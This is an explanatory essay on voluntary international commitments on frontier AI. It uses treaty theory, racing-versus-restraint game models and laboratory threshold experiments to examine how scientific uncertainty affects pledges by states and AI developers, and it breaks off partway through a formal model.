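# Voluntary international commitments on frontier AI and how scientific uncertainty affects them

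## What a voluntary international commitment is and how its effect is judged

A voluntary international commitment is a public promise by a state or company that carries no legal penalty if broken. Governments have long used such promises to deal with pollution and weapons. Since 2023, governments and companies have also made them about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, states acknowledged that these models could do serious harm and promised to cooperate on the risks. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them.

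Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that many existing international initiatives on AI risk rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and that many researchers think this leaves AI with less oversight than other high-risk industries. Whether those researchers are right depends partly on whether participants keep their commitments and whether doing so changes anything.

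### Treaties, standards and company policies

A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), places a legal duty on the states that ratify it. The code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments issued in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process is voluntary, so a developer breaks no law by ignoring it.

The legal difference matters less between states than between companies, as the political scientist Charles Lipson argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991). Domestic courts can make a company pay for breaking a contract, but nobody can do the same to a sovereign state, so Lipson considered the phrase "binding agreement" hyperbole in international affairs. In his view, states use treaty language to signal that they are serious. The more formal and public the pledge, and the more senior the officials who make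 it, the more reputation a state loses by breaking it. A voluntary commitment puts less of a state's reputation at risk, though one made by a head of government at a televised summit risks more than a memorandum initialed by an official.

Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, prefer a graded scheme to the division between binding and non-binding agreements that many lawyers still use. The scheme, set out in 2000 by the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal, ranks agreements by obligation (how far the parties owe a legal duty), precision (how exactly the text fixes their conduct) and delegation (whether a third party interprets the rules and settles disputes). A voluntary commitment by definition carries no legal obligation, and it is often vague, but it can be precise and can delegate. For example, a developer could promise to run a named test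 before every release and to let an outside laboratory judge the result.

A technical standard is a shared specification, such as a common format for reporting test results. Abbott (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, describes standards as something states and private actors create to coordinate and limit individual behaviour. A company can use a standard for its own convenience without any obligation to others. It makes a commitment only when it publicly promises to follow the standard.

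The same goes for a company's private policy. Managers can write an internal rule and drop it days later, and no outsider has grounds to complain. If the company publishes the rule as a promise, outsiders can object when it is dropped, but the company can still drop it. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a US military AI programme, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that pledge in early 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical landscape. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, presents this as a warning that a company can withdraw whenever it likes and may face no repercussions.

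Wildeford also describes how a promise can later acquire legal weight. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do. If enough developers adopt a practice, and experts come to regard it as sensible, a court may treat it as part of reasonable care. A developer that skipped the practice could then lose a lawsuit, even though no legislature required it.

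Parties can also arrange their promises in different ways. Under pledge and review, each party decides what to promise, and the others later examine how well it kept that promise. A conditional pledge takes effect only if a stated event occurs or if others do the same. For example, a developer might promise to stop training a model if its rivals stop too.

### Why parties prefer an informal promise

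Lipson found four reasons why states avoid a treaty: they want to act quickly, avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, and be able to revise the deal later.

Informal agreements can be much faster to reach than treaties, as the Cold War shows. American and Soviet negotiators spent seven years on SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and the US Senate never ratified it. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis through an exchange of messages in which Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba and Kennedy agreed not to invade. The United States also agreed to withdraw its own outdated missiles from Turkey and Italy, but kept that part of the deal unwritten because it would have embarrassed Washington in front of its allies. As Lipson points out, nobody could say that the two states chose an informal deal because the matter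 was minor.

A voluntary commitment is public by definition, so it can't offer secrecy of that sort, although its drafters can serve a weaker form of the same motive by leaving awkward questions vague. Avoiding ratification is a more important motive. It lets a government act without its legislature and can save a deal that would otherwise stall. For example, the United States and the European Community gave up on a competition policy treaty because it would have needed the consent of Congress and every member state, and they settled for looser arrangements.

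Ease of revision is the motive most relevant to a poorly understood risk. Governments hesitate to commit to a long agreement when they cannot tell who will gain or lose from it, and a new technology may make a fair agreement lopsided. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, keeps its production quotas informal for this reason, though its members' economies depend on them. Abbott and Snidal also argue that softer arrangements help parties deal with uncertainty, give up less sovereignty, and compromise more easily when they want different things.

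But parties can abandon such a deal as easily as they can amend it. Lipson treats a reputation for reliability as a deposit that a state forfeits if it breaks its word. Reputation gives a state reason to keep its promise only while the future agreements it would lose are worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. Governments discount the future heavily in a war or an economic crisis, so their promises are least reliable when the stakes are highest. A developer that believed it was months away from a decisive lead over its competitors would face a similar temptation to break its commitments.

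### Two games

Whether a bare promise is likely to work depends on what each party would want to do if it trusted the other. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In both, two AI developers, A and B, can each restrain themselves by holding back a new model until they have finished testing it, or race by releasing it at once. In the tables below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

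In a prisoners' dilemma each party does best by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated:

| Prisoners' dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore gets one point more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back. A developer that races while its rival holds back is free riding, because it benefits from the rival's restraint without giving up anything itself.

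Now suppose B promises to restrain, and let p be the probability A assigns to B's restraint. A's expected payoff is 2 + 2p from racing and 1 + 2p from restraining, so racing is better by one point whatever p is. A promise can only change p, so here it has no effect on A's choice, even if everyone believes it.

In a coordination game each party wants to cooperate as long as it expects the others to:

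| Coordination game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that the two highest payoffs have traded places, so restraint by both is now worth more to A than a solo lead. A's expected payoff is 2 + p from racing and 1 + 3p from restraint, where p is the probability that B holds back, so A prefers restraint whenever p is above one half. If A initially puts that probability at 30 percent, it races. If a promise raises the figure to 70 percent, A holds back instead. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) makes the related argument that states leave some agreements non-binding because, where a shared focal point is enough to produce compliance, a treaty adds burdens without increasing compliance.

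Even here, a developer that secretly intends to race has a reason to promise restraint, because it still does better if its rival restrains itself (3 against 2). To be believable, a promise therefore needs a track record behind it or some way of checking it.

Wildeford thinks AI companies are in a prisoners' dilemma. Companies that neglect safety move faster and may capture the market, which puts pressure on the rest to follow, so Wildeford concludes that voluntary commitments will probably have to give way to binding rules. That may well be right, but it depends on a judgement about payoffs. A developer that thought an untested release could ruin the whole industry, itself included, would face the payoffs in the lower table. Developers' beliefs about the danger therefore help determine which game they are playing.

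A and B can escape the dilemma if they face the choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose again every year, and each threatens to race forever if the other ever races. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a party puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Restraint forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Racing now brings 4 this year and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when d is one half or more. The threat provides most of the incentive for restraint, while the promise defines what counts as a breach.

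### Keeping a promise and changing behaviour

Compliance means doing what was promised. A promise's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so counting broken promises doesn't measure effect. Suppose a developer promises to let outsiders test eight of its next ten models, and does so. It has complied fully, but if it would have let them test eight anyway because its customers insisted, the promise had no effect. Suppose a second developer makes the same promise but lets outsiders test only six models. It has broken its promise, but if it would otherwise have let them test only two, the promise led to four more models being tested.

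The main dispute over how to interpret compliance comes from two articles reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg, 2006). Both are about treaties, but their reasoning also applies to voluntary commitments.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They concede that nobody can prove this statistically, since there is no clear way to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They defend it as the more useful assumption for anyone trying to improve compliance. Officials follow existing rules because recalculating every decision takes considerable resources, and states seldom sign agreements that don't suit them. They think deliberate violation is rare. They cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane of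 two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

They argue that most apparent breaches have other causes. One is ambiguity. The international trade rules of the time forbade import quotas, so the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese steel makers "volunteered" to limit their sales to the United States, and it was debatable whether this broke the rules. Another is lack of capacity. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several successor states lacked the knowledge and money to destroy the nuclear weapons that Moscow had agreed to destroy. A third is the time that large social and economic changes take after an agreement is signed. If these are the usual causes, clearer wording, technical help and openness about performance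 will do more good than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that little follows from it. States choose which agreements to sign. If they mostly sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway, they will comply almost perfectly without enforcement, and their record will not show whether they would keep a demanding promise. Keohane's forty cases in two centuries fit this account as well as they fit the other.

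To address this problem, Downs and colleagues propose measuring an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two trading states to show why depth matters. Without an agreement, each state would charge a 100 percent tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but as the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. In the model, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a threat to suspend cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

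Downs and colleagues' evidence from arms control is suggestive. The United States and the Soviet Union complied with treaties that kept certain weapons out of space, Antarctica and the seabed, where neither had cost-effective plans for a major weapons system. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The agreements at the end of the Cold War are harder for them to explain, since START cut nuclear warheads by about 40 percent with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was falling apart, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. That is fair, but their own measure also depends on estimating what would have happened without a treaty. They base the estimate on conditions at signing or on the trend beforehand, and they admit that both methods are crude.

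Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 governments limited how much oily water a tanker could discharge at sea, but ships exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and visible to inspectors, and compliance became almost perfect. Those who share the Chayeses' outlook attribute the improvement to this visibility. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Easier inspection and stiffer penalties came in together, so the case cannot show how much either would have achieved alone. Downs and colleagues have a stronger argument on trade. Governments that broke the rules by subsidising their farmers rarely claimed to be confused about what their partners expected. Domestic producers wanted protection, and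 politicians gained by providing it.

The Chayeses' article contains an answer to the charge of shallowness. They hold that negotiation changes what governments want. As ministries argue, scientists report and outside groups press their case, a state may come to see its interests differently. An estimate based on conditions at signing would count these changes as something the state "would have done anyway", and so miss part of the agreement's effect. They also argue that a loose first agreement can lead to stricter ones. Members of the International Labour Organization, for example, at first agreed only to put its proposals before their national authorities, and the organisation went on to draft specific conventions on workers' rights.

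Downs and colleagues' suspicion that high compliance may reflect undemanding promises should carry more weight for voluntary commitments than for treaties. Under pledge and review, each party drafts its own promise, so it can promise only what it already planned to do. A high rate of kept promises is therefore weak evidence that the commitments had an effect until someone has estimated what the parties would have done without them.

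### Four kinds of uncertainty

Ignorance about a risk can enter at several points, and it does not have the same consequences at each.

Threshold uncertainty means not knowing the point at which a danger sets in. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating AI models at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training, a ten-thousandfold difference. Impact uncertainty means not knowing how bad the harm will be once that point is passed. An AI system that escaped human control might do damage that engineers could repair within a week, or it might lead to human extinction, as some experts believe.

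Cost uncertainty means not knowing what restraint or a safe substitute will cost. A developer that delays a model by three months for extra tests cannot know in advance how many customers it will lose to a rival. Monitoring uncertainty means not knowing whether the other parties are keeping their promise. A government that has agreed to limit the size of its AI training runs cannot easily see what its rival is doing inside a guarded data centre.

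Uncertainty about thresholds, impact or how much developers give up by holding back makes it hard to tell which of the two tables applies. If the harm from racing is large and likely to fall on the racer too, leading alone is worth less than shared restraint, and a promise may be enough. If the harm looks small or remote, or restraint seems to mean giving up a lot, developers face the dilemma again. Two developers who read the same evidence differently may even disagree about which table applies.

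Monitoring uncertainty can undermine cooperation even when everyone agrees about the danger. In the coordination game it keeps p low, because a promise that nobody can check is easier to doubt. In the repeated prisoners' dilemma it weakens the threat of retaliation. If a rival notices a breach only with probability q, a party that races once faces permanent retaliation only with that probability, and restraint requires d ≥ 1/(1 + q). With perfect monitoring (q = 1), the threshold is one half, as before. If the rival notices one breach in four, each developer must value next year's payoff at 80 percent or more of this year's. If it notices none, no amount of patience will sustain restraint.

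## Laboratory games about avoiding a threshold

Researchers can't directly observe the parties' payoffs in a real negotiation, but in a laboratory they can set the payoffs, pay people according to what they do, and change one feature at a time. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) used this method in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* to study how uncertainty about exactly where a danger begins affects promises.

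### The chip game

The economists Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. The instructions never mentioned climate change, so the students' opinions about it could not affect how they played.

Each player began with €31. They could spend €11 of it on chips for a common pot, and the other €20 was a reserve they could lose but not spend. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each, which represented ordinary cuts in emissions, and up to ten at €1 each, which represented removing carbon dioxide from the air. Players kept whatever they did not spend. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever had bought it. If the pot ended up below a threshold, every player lost about €15.

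Each of the ten players first proposed a total contribution for the group and pledged a number of their own chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges and knew they were not binding. The players then chose their actual contributions simultaneously. If the threshold or the size of the loss was still undetermined, a volunteer spun a computerised wheel to set it. Players knew each other only by letters, and they practised five times with changing partners before the single round that counted.

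There were four versions of the game, with ten groups in each. In the table, the pledges are totals for a group of ten.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Mean proposal | Mean total pledged | Mean total given | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
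| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one player gave far less than they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups gave so little that the loss was certain. The other four faced a risk of between 80 and 93 percent, and all of them suffered the loss when the wheel was spun.

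The payoffs explain the success of the first two versions. If everyone gives 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, each player spends €6, gets €7.50 back from the pot and finishes with €32.50. If nobody gives anything, each finishes with €16. If nine players give 15 chips and the tenth gives nothing, the tenth saves €6, but 135 chips are not enough, so everyone bears the loss and the tenth finishes with €22.75. Each player wants to give as long as the others do, which makes this a coordination game.

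When players knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least as much as they had pledged, and the great majority proposed exactly 150 chips. When they did not know it, roughly four in five gave less than they had pledged. Those groups would have done best to fill the pot to 200 chips, which would have removed the risk altogether, but only about a third of players proposed that. In a questionnaire afterwards, players explained that a lower figure seemed more credible and so more likely to persuade others to give. The groups with the uncertain threshold pledged slightly more than the other groups but gave about half as much, so their pledges alone would have made them look more ambitious.

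Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but every possible loss was large enough to make giving worthwhile. A player who gives nothing while the others give 15 chips each saves €6 and forgoes €0.75 from the pot, so giving is worthwhile if the loss exceeds €5.25. The smallest loss on the wheel was nearly twice that. The result therefore applies to parties who agree that the harm will be serious but are unsure how serious. It is a weaker guide to a dispute in which some parties think the harm may be trivial, as some do about the loss of control over AI systems.

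### What one more chip is worth

The uncertain threshold did so much damage because it made the game a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose the pot holds between 100 and 200 chips. One more chip lowers the probability of the €15 loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, and the pot pays each player a further €0.05. A player who contributes an expensive chip therefore spends €1 and gets €0.20 back. But all ten players receive that €0.20, so the group gains €2 for the €1 spent. The group does best if the pot reaches 200, but each player does best by leaving the expensive chips to the others.

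A purely selfish player would give nothing. A cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns €0.20 inside the range but only €0.05 below it, and the ten players' 100 cheap chips together take the pot only to the bottom of the range. Only about three in ten real players gave nothing, and slightly more gave exactly ten chips, the number of cheap chips each player held.

The same sum works for any width of range. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, an expensive chip returns 0.05 + 15/w euros to its giver. That covers the €1 price only if

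0.05 + 15/w ≥ 1, or w ≤ 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8.

If the others give, a player gains by giving too when the range is narrower than about 16 chips, but loses by it when the range is wider.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They added three narrower ranges to two of the versions from 2012, for a total of 500 players, and kept the midpoint at 150 chips throughout.

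| Threshold (chips) | Giver's return on a €1 chip | Mean total given | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | depends on the others | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the formula predicted it would. With a threshold range of 145 to 155 chips, four groups gave enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had a 30 to 80 percent chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, no group had any chance, because even the most generous gave only 139 chips, one short of the bottom of the range.

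The figure of 16 chips applies only to this game. The dividing line is the loss each player would suffer, divided by the net cost of a chip to its giver. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the line would move to about 158 chips, and players would have a reason to give even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test so large a loss, so this is only a prediction. But it suggests that people can tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold if they expect the harm to themselves to be worse. An AI developer that believed a disaster would ruin it along with everyone else could justify restraint with less precise science than one that expected most of the damage to fall on others.

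Players also give more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. In a companion experiment, *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 100 students play the chip game without a threshold, so that chips brought only their steady €0.05 return. These groups gave 49 chips on average, against 77 with the uncertain threshold. Yet a third gave at least what they had pledged, compared with 18 percent under the uncertain threshold, where players pledged and gave more but fell further short of their pledges.

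### Unknown odds and late warnings

The players in those experiments knew the odds, since every value on the wheel was equally likely, but negotiators seldom do. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) studies unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity. In the experiment, 300 Magdeburg students received €40 each and played in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account was below the threshold at the end, every player lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

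Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. For the rest, it could be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240, and only half of these groups knew the odds of each amount. In one version with unknown odds, a student left the room and spread 50 balls over a blank grid without knowing their purpose. The arrangement of the balls set the odds, which neither the players nor the experimenters knew.

All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. In each version with known odds, two groups in ten would have reached that amount. In the two versions with unknown odds, one in ten and none in ten would have done so.

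Players in every version had initially proposed similar totals, around €120. Most kinds of uncertainty made them react strongly to what the others did first. Where the student had placed the balls, the least generous group put in €6 in the first round and the most generous put in €14. By the end, the gap had grown from €8 to €92. Groups whose members contributed evenly also did better. These are correlations, and groups that start well may simply contain more cooperative people, but many players said they cut their contributions after seeing others give little.

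Dannenberg and colleagues cite experiments by the economist Michael McBride in which uncertainty about the threshold lowered contributions when the shared benefit was small but could raise them when the benefit was large. This fits the prediction that such uncertainty does less harm when the stakes are higher.

If uncertainty about the threshold is the problem, better science might solve it, even if it arrives late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) reused the ten-round game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. The threshold was either $120 or a random amount between $0 and $240. After the fifth round, some of the groups with the uncertain threshold received an unexpected message narrowing the range, which represented new scientific findings.

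| Threshold | Mean total given | Mean chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120, known from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 (a 70% cut) | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 (a 90% cut) | $124 | 61% |

The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, and the less precise one did not. The evidence that the more precise warning made groups safer is weaker, because with only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42 to 61 percent could easily be chance (P = 0.162, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six if the warning had no effect). Groups given the more precise warning also aimed for the middle of the new range, a total of $120, which left them with an even chance of losing nearly everything. Another $2 from each player would have made them safe, but only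 two of the ten groups gave that much.

Uncertainty did less damage here than in the chip game, where it left groups with almost no chance of success. One possible reason is that players saw each other's contributions after every round and could respond. Another is that the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, so each dollar reduced the risk, starting with the first, whereas the first 100 chips in Magdeburg did not reduce it at all.

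*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) reports a later experiment with 750 online players in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens to spend over ten rounds. The threshold was either low, averaging half of the group's tokens, or high, averaging three quarters. When it was low, groups gave about as much if the threshold was uncertain (50 to 150 tokens) as if it was known to be exactly 100. All of the groups with the known threshold reached 100 tokens, compared with 80 percent of the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (P = 0.050). Hurlstone and colleagues think contributions stayed at a similar level because the range was narrower than in earlier games of this type.

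At the high level, uncertainty clearly hurt cooperation. When groups knew the threshold was exactly 150 tokens, 64 percent reached it. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, only 28 percent of groups gave 150 or more. But more than a third of groups failed even when they knew the threshold, so precise knowledge of the danger did not guarantee cooperation when avoiding it required large contributions.

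Other groups began with the low, uncertain threshold and were warned halfway through that it was higher than they had thought. They then gave much more, but only 28 percent of groups reached 150 tokens when the warning put the threshold between 135 and 165, and 36 percent when it put the threshold between 145 and 155. Neither rate was significantly higher than that of the groups that had faced the high, uncertain threshold from the start.

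The rules made it hard to catch up, because five players could add at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had contributed 50 by the halfway point needed the maximum from every player in every remaining round. A warning about AI could similarly come too late if developers had already released the systems it concerned.

The groups made pledges twice, before the first round and again halfway through the game. Only the second pledges predicted what the groups gave. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that governments should renew their pledges whenever new evidence arrives.

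### Whether reviewing pledges helps

Every group in these experiments could make pledges, so comparing the groups cannot isolate the effect of pledging. Hurlstone and colleagues' 2025 paper describes an experiment by the economist Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues that comes closer. Groups of six faced a known threshold, and for three rounds the software made half of the players give the maximum and the other half give nothing. Far more groups avoided the loss when players could then make non-binding pledges than when they could not. Pledges let those who had given nothing signal that they would make up for it, and the others were willing to believe them. This result is consistent with the theory of coordination games.

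Governments built the Paris Agreement on a procedure called pledge and review. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether this procedure can make pledges work when the threshold is uncertain, using 195 students in groups of five. Each player held five cheap chips and fifteen expensive ones, at the same prices as before. The threshold lay somewhere between 50 and 100 chips, and missing it cost each player €20. Inside that range, an expensive chip returned on average 0.05 + 20/50 = €0.45 to its giver and €2.25 to the group, so players again faced a prisoners' dilemma.

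The group first settled on a target, then each player made a pledge, and then they contributed in two stages. In three versions of the game, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do. They did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end, depending on the version. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Review raised targets and pledges more reliably than it raised contributions. Grading at the end produced the best results, with contributions 19 percent higher than without review and an average risk of the loss of 62 percent instead of 84 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap in contributions at least that large about one time in nine (P = 0.112), so this is suggestive evidence at most. The other two versions of review had no detectable effect on contributions.

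Barrett and Dannenberg's statistical analysis suggests how review may have worked. Review led players to propose higher targets, which were associated with higher pledges. Higher pledges raised what players expected each other to give, and players who expected more gave more. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that the prospect of a bad grade directly made anyone give more.

The timing of the review also affected what players rewarded. When they graded each other right after the pledges, those who promised more got better grades, since there was nothing else to judge. When they graded at the end, players who had pledged more got worse grades than others who contributed the same amount, because those who promised a lot often failed to deliver it. A review of AI companies' plans can also reward large promises if it takes place before anyone can see what the companies do.

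Free riders caused most of the harm. In the six groups that gave so little that the loss was certain, an average of 1.7 members gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.1 in the eleven most successful groups. The more cooperative players also cut back once they saw someone free riding.

*A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2022) gives a more hopeful account of pledge and review. In its model, each party proposes only its own contribution, and then every party must approve the whole set. If any party refuses, they all wait and start again.

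If A knows exactly how much a delay would hurt B, A can cut its pledge until B is only just willing to accept. B does the same to A, and both end up pledging only what they would have done anyway. If A is instead unsure how patient B is, each cut in A's pledge raises the probability that B will be patient enough to refuse, so A pledges more to reduce that risk.

Harstad shows that, with two parties, A's pledge is the one that maximises

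(A's gain) × (B's gain)^w,

where w is the weight that B's interests receive. If w is zero, A considers only itself. If w is one, both sides count equally. The weight rises as A becomes less certain about B's tolerance for delay, and it falls if the same events tend to make both sides patient or impatient together. Under common assumptions it stays below one half, so pledges are better than nothing but still too low. The helpful uncertainty in this model concerns how badly the other side wants a deal. It has nothing to do with where the danger begins.

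Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, tested a simplified version of the model, based on an earlier draft, with students in Auckland. Two players each held 12 units of money. Every unit a player contributed paid 0.75 to each player, so the contributor lost 0.25 and the other player gained 0.75. In the versions with review, the players pledged and then voted, and the contributions went ahead only if both voted yes.

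Without review, players contributed 2.6 units on average. With review, they contributed 5.5 when each player was paid a fixed 12 units if the deal failed. In two other versions with review, each player received either 6 or 18 units at random if the deal failed. Contributions averaged 3.5 when players knew these amounts before pledging and 3.3 when they learned them only afterwards. Average earnings were about 10 percent higher in all three versions with review than without it.

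Review helped, but not in the way the model predicted. According to the model, players who were uncertain about the payments would pledge all 12 units, but they pledged about 6. Some players voted for the agreement even though they would have earned more if it had failed, apparently out of kindness, and this gave their partners less reason to make a generous offer. Review worked best when players were certain about the payments, because it let cooperative people make a high pledge without risking exploitation.

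The vote also let players punish a stingy partner at little cost to themselves. Suppose one player pledges 12 units and the other pledges 6. If the deal goes ahead, the first earns 13.5 units and the second earns 19.5. A no vote by the first player reduces their own earnings by 1.5 units and their partner's by 7.5.

The two experiments reached different results because they tested different kinds of review. Players in Magdeburg could only express an opinion of each other, whereas either player in Auckland could cancel the whole deal, and the software carried out the pledges automatically once both had approved it. Because voluntary commitments have no such automatic enforcement, Lippert and Tremewan's result is better evidence for conditional pledges that somebody can enforce than for a procedure in which governments or companies publish their plans and comment on each other's.

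### From students to states and developers

These experiments are useful because they allow a comparison that real cases don't. Groups in the chip game were randomly assigned to face an uncertain threshold or not, so the difference between 151 chips and 77 is good evidence of the uncertainty's effect.

The direction of such an effect is more likely to carry over to governments and companies than its size. When the threshold could fall anywhere in a wide range, groups had almost no chance of escaping the loss in the chip game and a 42 percent chance in Western Australia. Online groups with a low threshold gave as much as if they had known it. Results differed this much even among volunteers playing similar games for small sums, so they cannot show how precisely scientists would have to locate a danger from AI before developers held back.

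The laboratory games leave out several things that might help cooperation. Students in Magdeburg played once with anonymous strangers, so a broken pledge could not damage their reputation. States and large companies deal with each other for decades and can impose sanctions, offer payments, or make one agreement depend on another.

These experiments also leave out much that makes cooperation harder. The players were identical, knew the price of every chip, and in the end saw exactly what everyone had given, so the experiments did not test the effects of cost uncertainty or monitoring uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg add that real pledges come in different units, which makes it hard to tell whether similar countries are making similar sacrifices. Commitments by AI developers are similarly hard to compare when each developer defines dangerous capabilities in its own way. The players also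 all accepted that the threshold existed, because they were told so in the instructions.

For AI, the most important thing these games leave out is rivalry. A student who kept a chip saved its price but gained nothing from being ahead of the others, whereas a developer or government may gain a lot by racing while its rivals hold back.

Suppose that each expensive chip a player gives in the chip game also costs that player another €1 because rivals gain an advantage. The dividing line then falls from 15.8 chips to 15/1.95, or about 7.7. The range of 145 to 155 chips, where groups came close to full cooperation, would now be too wide because it spans 10 chips.

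Rivalry could even undo the benefit of a known threshold. A player who expects the others to give 135 chips gains €9.75 more by giving 15 than by giving nothing. A prize of more than €9.75 for being the only player to give nothing would make that the better choice, even though the player would know that it would cause the loss for everyone. A bigger loss could outweigh the prize, but only for a player who expected to suffer it too.

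## Formal models of uncertainty and restraint

Players in the laboratory games gave less when they did not know where the danger began. But agreement may be easier when people cannot tell whether a rule will help or hurt them, because anyone who might turn out to be the loser has a reason to settle on a fair rule. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan coined the term "veil of uncertainty" for this in 1985, and the political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to environmental negotiations between states.

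### Signing before anyone knows who loses

Suppose a proposed rule will bring one of two states a gain of 10 and the other a loss of 4, and each has an even chance of being the winner. Before they know which, each expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 4 = 3 from the rule and nothing without it, so both sign. If they wait for a study that identifies the loser, the loser refuses because it would get −4 with the rule and 0 without it. The rule then fails, and the two states miss a joint gain of 6.

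If the study arrives after both states have signed, the loser would still be 4 better off outside the agreement. Because the commitment is voluntary, the loser will keep it only if breaking it would lead to losses of more than 4 from damaged reputation or retaliation. Not knowing who will lose makes it easier for the states to sign, but this stops helping once they find out.

In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Na and Shin (1998) found the same effect among three countries negotiating over pollution. Fujita (2005) sets out an easy-to-follow version of their model in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*. Each country's payoff is its share of the benefit times the total cut by all three, minus half the square of its own cut. The shares add up to 1. If all three cooperate, each cuts by 1. If one leaves, it cuts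 only by its own share, and the other two each cut by the sum of their shares.

A country with share θ does at least as well by staying only if θ + 1.5θ² ≥ ½, which means a share of one third or more. Before anyone knows the shares, each country expects exactly one third and is just willing to stay. Once the shares come out, every country with less than a third wants to leave, and unless the shares are equal there is always at least one. For example:

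| Country's share of the benefit | Payoff if all three cooperate | Payoff if it alone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.465 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.340 |
| Sum | 1.500 | 1.430 |

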